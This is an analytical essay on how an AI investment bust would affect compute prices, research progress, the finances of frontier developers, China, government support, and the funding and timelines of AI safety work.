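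However, METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers who can write code much faster also want to run many more experiments, so Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute for them. Tadepalli assumes that progress in software is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic raised both by the same factor, AI accounts for 55% of their joint effect. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra compute.

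Those shares hold only if Anthropic could get more compute without the price rising. During a chip shortage the price probably would rise, and AI would then deserve more of the credit. AI's share would return to 80% only if the price rose about 2.5-fold every time Anthropic doubled its research compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

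A bust would take away the extra compute but leave the AI researchers. Under Tadepalli's formula, ten times the labor with the same compute makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both would make it ten times as fast. The speedup from labor alone would be much smaller if labor and compute could hardly replace each other. In the extreme case, a team that already has more ideas than it can test gains nothing from more ideas. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth at the scale of a frontier developer.

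Adding labor to the equation for methods gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to contribute. Whitfill and colleagues give labor about two thirds of the weight and experiments one third. If research compute grew 1.47-fold a year instead of tripling, labor would have to grow about sevenfold a year, rather than 1.6-fold as OpenAI's staff did, to keep the horizon growing as fast as before. Cotra's estimate suggests that Anthropic may have managed that for one year, but it would have to happen every year.

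AI systems that do research also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inference compute among the inputs that could hold back research, along with experiments, training compute, data and human labor. A bust would slow growth in inference compute, experiments and training compute at once. Idle chips could run many AI researchers cheaply if the bust came from a shortfall in demand, but not if it came from a credit squeeze.

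People could become the bottleneck as well. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. But models are improving quickly at narrower research work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. This was a pilot with a single task, but making training more efficient would be especially useful if chips were scarce.

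### How far better methods depend on compute

Better methods may depend on compute for a reason the two equations leave out. Some methods save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of that period. Most innovations each saved less than half of the compute. Together, the innovations whose benefit did not depend on scale saved less than 90%.

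The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth as much compute as an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of quality, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2017 and estimated the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. The Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

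If that is typical, part of what people call algorithmic progress came from growing compute and would slow when that growth slowed. A bust would not reverse those gains, because the large chip clusters would still exist. But the evidence comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so the results for large training runs are extrapolations.

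Discovering a method may take far less compute than taking full advantage of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogs 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. A bust is therefore unlikely to stop the flow of ideas, since thousands of universities and small companies could afford eight H100s, especially if rental prices collapsed. But the compute needed for the more demanding innovations roughly doubled each year, and those could be the ones frontier developers would miss most.

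### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Some people think a bust would help AI progress because, without easy money, developers would have to build models that do more with fewer chips. Telecom Live's *A bursting bubble would be great for AI*, a repost of an opinion article, makes this argument and compares AI developers to companies that invent energy-saving methods when energy gets expensive.

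The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of doing more with less computing power. US export rules kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, so DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Its engineers reduced the data that chips had to exchange and did much of the arithmetic at low precision. By DeepSeek's account, the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, worth $5.6 million at rental prices. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was no better than V3 on most benchmarks.

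DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 left out earlier research and experiments, as the company said at the time. It could also draw on the resources of its parent, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 A100s before the export rules took effect. V3 is therefore good evidence that pressure can make the final training run much cheaper, but weaker evidence about the cost of the research that made this possible. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

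Moonshot, the Chinese developer whose cheap Kimi K3 model alarmed investors in July 2026, also has strong reasons to be efficient. Yet it expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November 2026. That would be a harsher loss than most developers would suffer in a bust, but the expectation fits Whitfill and colleagues' model better than it fits the scarcity argument.

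The scarcity argument also depends on a bust making compute scarce, but a bust caused by weak demand would give developers less reason to save chips. Developers were already under pressure to save them in 2026, when chips were scarce and Microsoft was getting much more work out of the ones it had. A bust would add to that pressure only if compute became even harder to get, and that would also leave less compute for the experiments that make savings possible.

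### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure better methods, by how much less compute a developer needs to match an existing model and by how much more capable a model becomes with the same compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the same improvement affects the two measures very differently.

By one estimate, training methods become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 37 times. At 3.5 times, a developer could match last year's model with 29% of the compute. But a new model trained with as much compute as last year's would have a time horizon only about 1.8 times as long (3.5^0.454). If a bust froze the size of training runs, the price of existing abilities could therefore still fall steeply, and many users would notice the lower prices more than the slower progress.

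Scarce computing power has so far mostly helped developers catch up. DeepSeek released R1, its first well-known reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length before answering worked. DeepSeek made that ability much cheaper and published its methods, but it already knew the ability was achievable. If the richest developers stopped attempting larger training runs, others could keep making those developers' last models cheaper for years, but they would have to discover for themselves which larger runs were worthwhile.

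## Who would keep training frontier models?

During a bust, developers that depend on new investors could lose the funding for large training runs just as chips became easier to get. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and if it divides that as it did in 2025, about half will go to experiments and training. By that rough measure, a company that wanted to keep up with OpenAI would need around $25 billion a year, plus researchers' salaries.

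### Companies that earn their money elsewhere

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, although Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion and Meta made $9.9 billion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the figures for Meta, and Yicai gives those for Amazon.

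| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Free cash flow if capital spending halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | more than $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $5.9 billion |

The last column assumes that each business kept bringing in the same cash. Microsoft's capital spending includes leased equipment that its free cash flow leaves out, so the table gives only a minimum for Microsoft.

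Negative free cash flow here means a company is expanding faster than its own business can pay for. It can still train models if it expands less, because it already owns most of the chips it needs. Alphabet's operations brought in $127 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, Rijo reports. At that pace, research on OpenAI's scale would take about 15% of its yearly operating cash. Alphabet's equipment lost $8.4 billion of book value in the third quarter, which is a low estimate of replacement costs because so many of its machines are new. If Alphabet spent twice that on replacements and built nothing else, it would have about $25 billion left over every quarter.

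If outside money stopped entirely, Alphabet could afford capital spending of roughly $170 billion a year, about 15% less than its plan for 2026. Meta's operations bring in about $130 billion a year, which almost covers its plan. But neither company could keep increasing its spending. Alphabet's is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and it sold $84.8 billion of shares in June to help pay for its data centers. The ratings agency S&P expects the largest spenders as a group to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029. A credit squeeze before then would force most of them to scale back.

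A demand shortfall would hurt them differently, by reducing the cash they bring in. Google's search, advertising and video business earned $39.2 billion of operating profit in the third quarter, so Alphabet could lose its entire $11.1 billion cloud profit and still pay for research. Amazon is more exposed because its cloud unit has long earned more than half of the company's operating profit.

Alphabet now sells its own AI chips, called TPUs, as complete systems, and the value of its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. If buyers disappeared, it could also install unsold TPUs in its own data centers and train models on them.

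### Who could order a cut

Whether these companies kept training would depend on who makes the decision as well as on their cash. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but holds 60.6% of the votes (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*), so he can choose every director. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes. Outside shareholders in either company can sell their shares but don't have enough votes to stop the spending.

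Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so their managers have less protection if investors demand cuts. Both also rely heavily on models from the developers they have invested in, though each trains its own. Microsoft has the most cash to spare and could become a bigger developer if OpenAI ran into trouble. An October 2025 deal allowed it to use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and to pursue the most advanced AI on its own.

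Meta has been preparing for a time when money is harder to raise. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) describes forecasts from May that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars of outside money over several years, starting as early as fall 2026. A committee of directors found that Meta had enough for its current needs but should raise more before Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI took the money investors had available. Zuckerberg would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. After eight months and 33 meetings, he and the committee agreed to create non-voting shares, which Meta can start selling in early 2027.

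Gerut reports that Meta could already have sold about $700 billion of ordinary shares without Zuckerberg losing his majority. The new shares therefore affect his willingness to raise money more than the amount Meta can raise. They would be of little use in a funding squeeze if nobody wanted to buy them.

Zuckerberg's record suggests that he would cut many other things before AI. Meta's shares fell by 64% in 2022, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. He laid off more than 20,000 people and reduced planned capital spending for 2023, yet the virtual reality division lost more in 2023 than in 2022. Meta is now moving money from that division to AI, and it cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026 while raising its AI budget. But Zuckerberg did eventually lose patience with a project he had named the company after, so he could lose patience with AI too.

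Even a founder with a voting majority has reasons to care about the share price. Meta gave employees $21 billion of stock in the first nine months of 2026. If its share price halved, it would have to give them twice as many shares to keep their pay the same, or make up the difference in cash. Replacing all of that stock with cash would take more than a fifth of the cash its operations bring in, at a time when rivals might be trying to hire its researchers.

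### Developers that live on their own sales

After its share sale, Anthropic entered the winter of 2026 with enough cash to meet its commitments into 2029 or 2030, even if its sales stopped growing or halved. Those sales cover the cost of running its existing models and much of the cost of training new ones.

In a demand shortfall, those commitments could help keep Anthropic's research going. It could run experiments on compute it had to pay for anyway, until it ran out of cash or persuaded its suppliers to release it from the commitments. In a credit squeeze, it would have less idle compute, but its sales would be growing and it would have little immediate need to borrow.

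OpenAI is in a weaker position. Excluding stock compensation, it spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. If a quarter of the year's planned compute spending fell in those three months, and half of it went to inference, the accounts would look roughly like this.

| Third quarter of 2026 | With research | Without research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
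| Compute for inference | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Compute for research | $6.3 billion | none |
| Staff and everything else | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Loss | $10.9 billion | $4.6 billion |

On these assumptions, users pay OpenAI more than it costs to run its existing models, even though most of them use ChatGPT for free. Their payments don't cover the rest of the company's costs. Even if OpenAI stopped all research computing, it would have to cut its other costs by more than half to break even.

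OpenAI does not publish how much cash it holds, but we can estimate from its losses how long a given sum would last. Each $50 billion would last about 14 months at the third quarter's rate, or nearly three years if OpenAI gave up research computing. Both estimates are rough, because its spending on compute is probably rising through the year and it could save the full $6.3 billion on research computing only if its suppliers let it out of contracts. It could also make the money last longer by limiting free use, selling more advertising or raising prices.

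Some of the money that investors have promised may also never arrive. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI meeting certain conditions. Investors often pay in stages so that they can withhold later payments. The size of a funding round can therefore overstate what a developer could spend in a bust.

A developer can't rely on its old models for long while competitors keep improving theirs, because customers would switch or insist on lower prices. If every developer stopped training at once, old models would keep their customers for longer, and the money saved on research could become profit. A developer short of cash would therefore gain most from stopping if the others stopped too, but Google and Meta would have little reason to join in. Transformer argued in late 2025 that the newer developers would survive only if lenders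 and investors stayed confident. That still seems right for OpenAI, but Anthropic now has much more time.

SpaceX owns the third large American developer of this kind and also has income from rockets and satellite internet. Its capital spending may approach $90 billion in 2026, far more than those businesses can pay for, and S&P expects its free cash flow to be negative too. Its AI division also earns money from a contract to supply computing power to Anthropic, a competitor.

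Either company can end that contract. If Anthropic did, SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year but get back a very large number of chips for its own training. It would have to pay for electricity and staff, which cost much less than the chips. SpaceX might train larger models early in a demand shortfall than it had during the boom, though in a credit squeeze it would probably prefer to keep collecting rent.

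### Who gets the chips when a neocloud fails

Neoclouds train few frontier models themselves, but a bankrupt neocloud's chips could help someone else train them. In the United States, the company would probably enter Chapter 11, a court procedure that lets a business keep operating while it settles its debts. The court stops lenders from seizing the chips immediately, which gives the company time to look for new money or a buyer. A judge has to approve any sale.

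Lenders with a claim on the chips have the strongest position. In an auction they can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash, so a lender owed $60 million can take over chips worth $40 million without spending anything. Many neoclouds put the chips and customer contracts for each loan into a separate subsidiary, which makes it easier to hand both to a new operator. Lenders with no claim on particular assets are repaid after them.

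The landlord has less protection, but the lenders need its building and power connection because the chips earn nothing without them. A bankrupt company can cancel its leases, and US law limits what the landlord can then claim for future rent. With 15 years left on a lease, the limit is about two and a quarter years' rent, and the landlord may receive only a fraction of that.

Suppose a deep demand shortfall has cut the rental price of an H100 to 69 cents an hour. Electricity and repairs cost 25 cents, leaving 44 cents to be split between the lender, which owns the chip, and the landlord, which owns the building. If the landlord still charged the usual 36 cents, the lender would keep 8 cents, or about $700 a year for each chip. The lender might prefer to sell the chips to a company with spare space of its own, which would keep all 44 cents, or about $3,900 a year. A landlord with no other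 tenant would therefore do well to accept a lower rent.

In a shortfall, the large clouds would have idle chips and little use for old ones. A failed neocloud's chips would probably stay in the same building under a new operator, at a lower rent, with the same customers if they still wanted them. A credit squeeze would attract far more bidders. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 in rented space earns $2.13 an hour above its running cost, or nearly $19,000 a year, so a cloud company with cash would want to buy it. Few chips would then sell for "cents on the dollar", though the failed neocloud's shares and unsecured debts might.

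Nvidia might end up with some of the chips, or at least paying for them. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, through April 2032, computing power that CoreWeave could not sell to others, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia also has a reason to keep a failing customer in business, because hundreds of thousands of used chips sold at auction would compete with its new ones. It could invest more money, arrange a merger or rent the chips for its own research.

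The more a bust stemmed from financial problems, the more computing power would pass to the largest clouds, which already own most of the world's AI compute. Competition authorities might object, but US merger rules can allow a company to buy a failing competitor if no better buyer exists. A neocloud close to bankruptcy would have a good case for this exception.

### Would cheap compute reach newcomers?

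Universities and start-ups could benefit from a glut by renting computing power, without having to win an auction. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model would cost $7.7 million at October's rent of $2.74 an hour, but only about $950,000 at 34 cents, a plausible rent in a severe glut. The cost of training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would fall from $85 million to $10.5 million. A well-funded university group could consider a run like V3's, and perhaps a national research program could consider one like Llama's.

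Those models date from 2024. Renting the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, about the size of the largest site in mid-2026, for three months would cost $6.6 billion at October's prices and about $800 million at 34 cents per H100-hour. Only a rich start-up or a government could pay that for one training run, and experiments would cost extra. There might also not be a single seller with enough matching chips in one place.

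Newcomers would find it easier to hire. After the dot-com crash, as Transformer points out, many skilled developers were looking for work at salaries start-ups could afford, and the remaining investors chose more carefully. But a crash also leaves start-ups with less money to pay them. In a credit squeeze, both chips and investors would be scarce, and start-ups would miss most of the benefits of cheap compute.

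Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give away their main product, so somebody with another source of income usually pays for the training. Alibaba, for example, releases its Qwen models and sells cloud computing, while Nvidia releases its Nemotron models and sells chips. A demand shortfall would give Nvidia even more reason to do this, since free models encourage people to use hardware that would otherwise go unsold. Nonprofits need grants. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI for open models, which would buy about 450 million H100-hours at glut prices. That is enough to repeat the V3 run many times, but it could match the scale of a 2026 frontier developer for a few weeks at most.

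### Would governments pay?

The argument over US support began in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a conference that a government guarantee could make it easier to fund data centers. She said later the same day that OpenAI was not asking for one. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier model developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

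Sacks's argument works well if only one developer fails. In a bust that closed the capital markets to all five, a failed developer's researchers and customers could still move to Google or Meta, but the independent developers might all weaken together. The government would then have to decide whether it was content with two or three companies at the frontier, all among the largest in the world.

Altman's refusal also left room for guarantees for American chip factories and for the government to build computing power of its own. A few days before Friar's remark, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. A 35% credit on $100 billion of equipment would be worth $35 billion, and lenders would care little whether the support was called a subsidy or a guarantee.

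The United States already supports AI investment in less direct ways. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the year they start using it. On $100 billion of chips, this can cut first-year tax by $21 billion, compared with about $4 billion under the normal schedule for such equipment. The rule only postpones tax, and it helps most if a company has profits to deduct from, so it favors Alphabet and Microsoft over a neocloud that loses money. The government has also lent $1 billion for the restart of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy, and it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. These precedents make it plausible that a rescue would come as a loan, a power deal or a purchase of shares, whatever officials had said about bailouts.

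Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that US developers would turn to military contracts after a bust. The Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2025, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI was losing almost $120 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a full $200 million contract would cover less than two days of its losses. Military spending on AI would have to grow enormously to pay for frontier training, though it could sustain a much smaller developer.

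Governments abroad have more money available, and some of it has already gone to American developers. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei estimated that at least $100 billion was available in the Middle East and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it, though he disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian governments. If all $100 billion went to OpenAI, it would cover the company's losses for a little over two years at the third quarter's rate.

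Gulf investors might want something in return that the developers' home governments would resist, such as large data centers in the Gulf. The money they invest also depends on oil and gas sales, which a global recession or a regional war could reduce during an AI bust. Still, sovereign funds can wait longer than lenders who need repayment on a fixed date, so they are among the more likely buyers of shares that other investors are selling.

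European governments have smaller ambitions. In 2025 the European Commission proposed investing €20 billion in up to five centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even together, the five would have less computing power than the largest American sites, measured in H100 equivalents, unless the Commission waited for newer chips. A glut would let it buy more for the same money. That might be the easiest way for public researchers in Europe to get a large training cluster, provided the plans survived a recession.

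### China after its share crash

Chinese AI shares had already crashed by late October 2026. Sterling, citing Reuters, reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, was about 40% below its midyear peak, a loss of roughly $480 billion. The broader CSI 300 index lost 8.5% in October, its worst month in more than a decade.

This is a poor test so far of whether developers keep training after a crash. Chipmakers and other hardware companies make up much of the STAR 50, while most of China's leading developers get their money elsewhere. Alibaba and Tencent have large profits from shopping, games and advertising. DeepSeek grew using profits from its parent hedge fund. Zhipu and MiniMax, two smaller developers, each raised more than $500 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They keep that money if their share prices fall, although selling more shares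 becomes harder.

It is also too soon after the crash to tell who will keep training frontier models. Companies' accounts for the last quarter of 2026 will not appear until 2027, and a model released in November may have been in training since the summer. The jump in capital spending at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu came before the crash, so it doesn't show how they responded.

Chip rents in China would be a better guide than release dates to whether developers there were short of money or chips. Rents for good chips should fall if developers lacked money and gave up capacity, but stay high if a chip shortage was slowing releases. In the autumn, before the crash had run its course, scarce hardware looked like the bigger problem, because data centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips were nearly full and Moonshot feared longer gaps between models because of the loss of Nvidia chips abroad.

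### Would an American bust help China?

Chatham House argues that a bust would shift AI markets toward Chinese developers. These developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and they have concentrated on smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. After a bust, American companies would lay off staff, raise prices and look for premium customers and military work. Chinese companies would take over the markets they left, especially in developing countries. Customers who built their systems on Chinese models would find it costly to switch back, so the change could outlast the bust.

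The article expected American investors to lose faith because language models had stopped improving much, but since then the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown faster than before. Weak revenue or a lack of credit could still cause a bust. Even then, the remaining models would be far better than those Chatham House had in mind, and American developers could go on selling them.

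The prediction of higher prices fits a credit squeeze, in which developers need cash and computing power is scarce. In a demand shortfall, American companies would have idle chips and would be more likely to cut prices, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Chinese developers would then lose some of their price advantage. The cheaper models they publish could also run on surplus American chips, and American cloud companies would then earn the rent.

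China's larger difficulty is hardware. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If the American stock stopped growing and China's stock doubled every year, China would catch up in just under three years. If the American stock still grew 1.47-fold a year, as it might after chip spending halved, catching up would take more than six years. China would also have to keep doubling its stock without free access to the best foreign chips, and its own chipmakers have struggled to make enough.

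Chinese developers could make up part of a shortfall in demand if they were allowed to rent or buy the surplus. They would be among the few customers who still wanted more computing power, and American owners with debts to repay would have strong reasons to lobby for permission. US policy has shifted before. In December 2025, Donald Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and less than a year later a new rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. A government trying to rescue neoclouds or Nvidia might find it cheaper to relax the rule than to fund a bailout.

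## Would a bust lower the risk from advanced AI?

After a bust, a few rich companies and perhaps some governments would keep training frontier models, though more slowly than before. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether that would make the world safer. They fear that developers will lose control of systems more capable than people, or that someone will use such systems to do enormous harm, and most want more time to prevent either outcome.

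A bust could delay dangerous AI by reducing spending on chips and researchers. It could also be evidence that dangerous AI was further off than people had thought. Either could be true without the other. For example, if a jump in interest rates cut off a developer's funding, its next model would arrive later, but the delay wouldn't be evidence about how hard that model was to build.

### What a crash would be evidence of

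*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a bubble would show that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a quick route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because there would be no bubble if they were. But the post defines a bubble as a failure to earn enough from AI to justify the investment, and accepts that this could happen even if AI transformed the economy. Free models are only months behind the best paid ones, which limits what the leading developers can charge, so a company could build AGI and still go bankrupt. The argument works only if whoever built AGI could charge enough for it to justify the investment.

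Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, gives another reason to doubt the inference. Nobody can invest in AI as a whole, only in particular companies and projects, and some of these bets contradict each other. For example, investors have bet both that a few countries will host data centers for the whole world and that every country will build its own. When it becomes clear which will happen, those who bet on the other will sell. Prices could therefore crash because AI had succeeded in a way that many investors did not expect.

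China's share crash in the autumn of 2026 does not seem to reflect a change in the technology. A Reuters analysis published in Ya Libnan, *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), found no obvious trigger. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centers, though the analysis also mentions worries about demand. The economist Dean Baker points out that Chinese AI was gaining global market share as the stocks fell (Baker, 2026, *After the AI Bubble Crashes*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) did not think the downturn necessarily meant trouble for the country's wider AI ambitions.

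A bust that began with disappointed customers would be much better evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 30% and assigns the chances shown below to each event. To revise the 30% after an event, they divide the chance that AGI is near and the event happens by the total chance of the event.

| What happens in the next few years | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Revised chance that AGI is near |
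|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders withdraw while demand is strong | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| More efficient software leaves chips idle | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Customers leave because AI can't do their work | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| No bust | 65% | 45% | 38% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for most plausible ones. Lenders can pull back whether or not AGI is near, so a credit squeeze barely changes the estimate. A bust that happens because AI can't do the work cuts the estimate to a third.

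The last row is relevant to an online debate from October 2025 about how much a crash should change people's minds. Some participants argued that anyone who would treat a crash as a sign that AGI is far away must treat a boom as a sign that it is close. The table is consistent with this, since avoiding a bust raises the estimate from 30% to 38%. Their opponents compared investment to chess. A computer that can't play chess is clearly a long way from AGI, but computers have played chess superbly since the 1990s without AGI following. Similarly, investors mostly expect AI to be better office software, so failing even at that would reveal much more than succeeding. The table is consistent with this too, because disappointed customers change the estimate by 20 points and the absence of a bust changes it by only eight.

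Tests of AI models would also be better evidence of their progress than share prices. If investors left because models had stopped improving, tests such as METR's would probably have shown the slowdown first, and treating the crash as further evidence of it would count the same information twice. In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell while models' time horizons were lengthening faster than before.

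### More time and weaker companies

The simplest argument for a bust is that it would give safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under human control, more time to work on existing models, and give lawmakers time to catch up with the technology. A glut of computing power would also make the research cheaper. A grant of $1 million pays for about 365,000 hours on an H100 at the October 2026 price of $2.74, and about 2.9 million hours at a glut price of 34 cents. In a credit squeeze, rents might rise instead, and the same grant would buy less.

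In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt Ellen (2025) wants campaigners to prepare to use a crash to restrict AI companies. Ellen argues that executives short of money would struggle to resist new restrictions, while journalists and the public would turn against them over the waste. Campaigners have suggested limits on compute, bans on collecting training data without permission, and laws that make developers pay for the harm their products do.

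Many people who want strict AI rules expect to get them after a "warning shot", an accident that frightens governments into acting. Ellen thinks a crash would be a better opportunity. Nobody knows when an accident will come, and one serious enough to change minds would mean models were already dangerous. Even then, the industry might keep its political support by promising safer versions.

Ellen does not expect the AI safety community to lead such a campaign. Many of its members have spent years advising companies and officials on the assumption that AI would soon be very powerful, and after a crash few people would listen to them. Ellen would rather fund experienced outside organizers who could bring together groups that often oppose each other and would be willing to use civil disobedience.

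Readers who replied to Ellen doubted that AI companies would all be weak at once. A failed developer would probably become part of a larger company, and its users would move to another product. Developers can also cut training and research quickly, whereas cloud companies need years of income from data centers they have already built. A glut of computing power would lower developers' largest cost, which might offset much of the funding they lost.

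Their doubts look stronger now. When Ellen wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, but by the end of 2026 Anthropic had enough cash to last for years even if its sales stopped growing. Ellen had also staked $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Under the terms that Remmelt and Marcus set out in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, at least two of three things had to happen:

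- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 fell below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 fell below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic each passed their yearly limits many times over in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so Ellen has lost. The terms were better suited to a demand shortfall than to a credit squeeze, because two of the three tests measure what developers earn from customers.

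A bust might also ease the race between developers, but probably only after the weakest had closed or been bought, and only if the survivors used their lead for more safety testing. A company that fears a rival will overtake it has a reason to cut that testing short, and a bust would leave fewer rivals. But a company fighting for survival has even more reason to hurry. OpenAI, which spends more than twice its revenue, would need new customers quickly if investors stopped covering its losses.

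### Safety budgets

Research on the dangers of future systems earns a developer nothing today, so it is an obvious target for cuts. Even in 2024, when money was easy to raise, OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Some safety work would survive because customers pay for it, such as making AI agents follow instructions and keep a company's data private.

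Much of the money for safety research outside AI companies comes from people who grew rich on technology shares. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is a major funder, and some other donors own stakes in Anthropic. A foundation with 60% of its money in AI companies and 40% in other shares would lose 48% of its wealth if AI shares fell by 60% and the others by 30%. If it kept giving away the same percentage of its wealth each year, its grants would roughly halve.

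Some donors hold AI shares as a strategy they call mission hedging. They think safety research will need the most money if AI advances quickly, which is also when the shares should be worth the most. In a bust they would have less money but more time. This works if a bust slows AI down. If share prices collapsed while research carried on, the donors would lose money without a matching fall in the danger. Someone who agrees with Ellen that a crash is the best time to act should instead want investments that gain when AI shares fall.

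These grants are small compared with the industry's spending. The effective altruism movement, which pays for much of this research, has perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year for all its causes, about as much as OpenAI lost every three days in the third quarter of 2026. One wealthy donor who had kept cash could make up most of the shortfall. Lost recruits might be harder to replace than lost money. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that funders and journalists would move on and that talented young people would find the field off-putting.

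### Too few owners or too many

People worry that a bust would concentrate compute in a few hands or spread it to careless people. Either could happen, depending on the kind of bust.

In a credit squeeze, chips still earn good rents, so companies with cash buy them. One person who replied to the LessWrong post expects survivors such as Google to have their pick of the failed companies' researchers and nearly finished data centers. Two or three developers would be easier for governments to watch than ten, and could more easily agree to slow down. But fewer outside experts would have the means to check the developers' work, and the people who controlled those companies would have a great deal of power. If governments paid for frontier training instead, they might keep it secret for military reasons. Rival states would also find it harder than rival companies to agree on limits, because no regulator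 has authority over them.

In a demand shortfall, the low rents that let a safety researcher's grant buy more computing time would be available to everyone else too. Many more groups could afford to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, but that would add little danger, since V3 dates from 2024 and anyone can already download it. Most of these groups still couldn't come close to affording a frontier training run, so a reckless billionaire or a hostile state is a more plausible worry than a criminal gang.

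### Would it change much?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, expected in 2025 that a financial crisis would at most modestly affect when AI becomes able to threaten humanity's survival. Leicht also thinks progress would continue. Companies had already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centers, and many researchers work on AI out of conviction and would stay. Leicht suggests the chips needed for AGI may already be on their way.

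The reply about Google estimates that, for progress to continue, a single developer would need two to four gigawatts of compute for training by 2030 and as much again for its users. It estimates that revenue of $40–80 billion a year should cover both. OpenAI was then expecting about $20 billion a year, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $68 billion a year. One company's customers could therefore pay for all of this compute if they did not leave.

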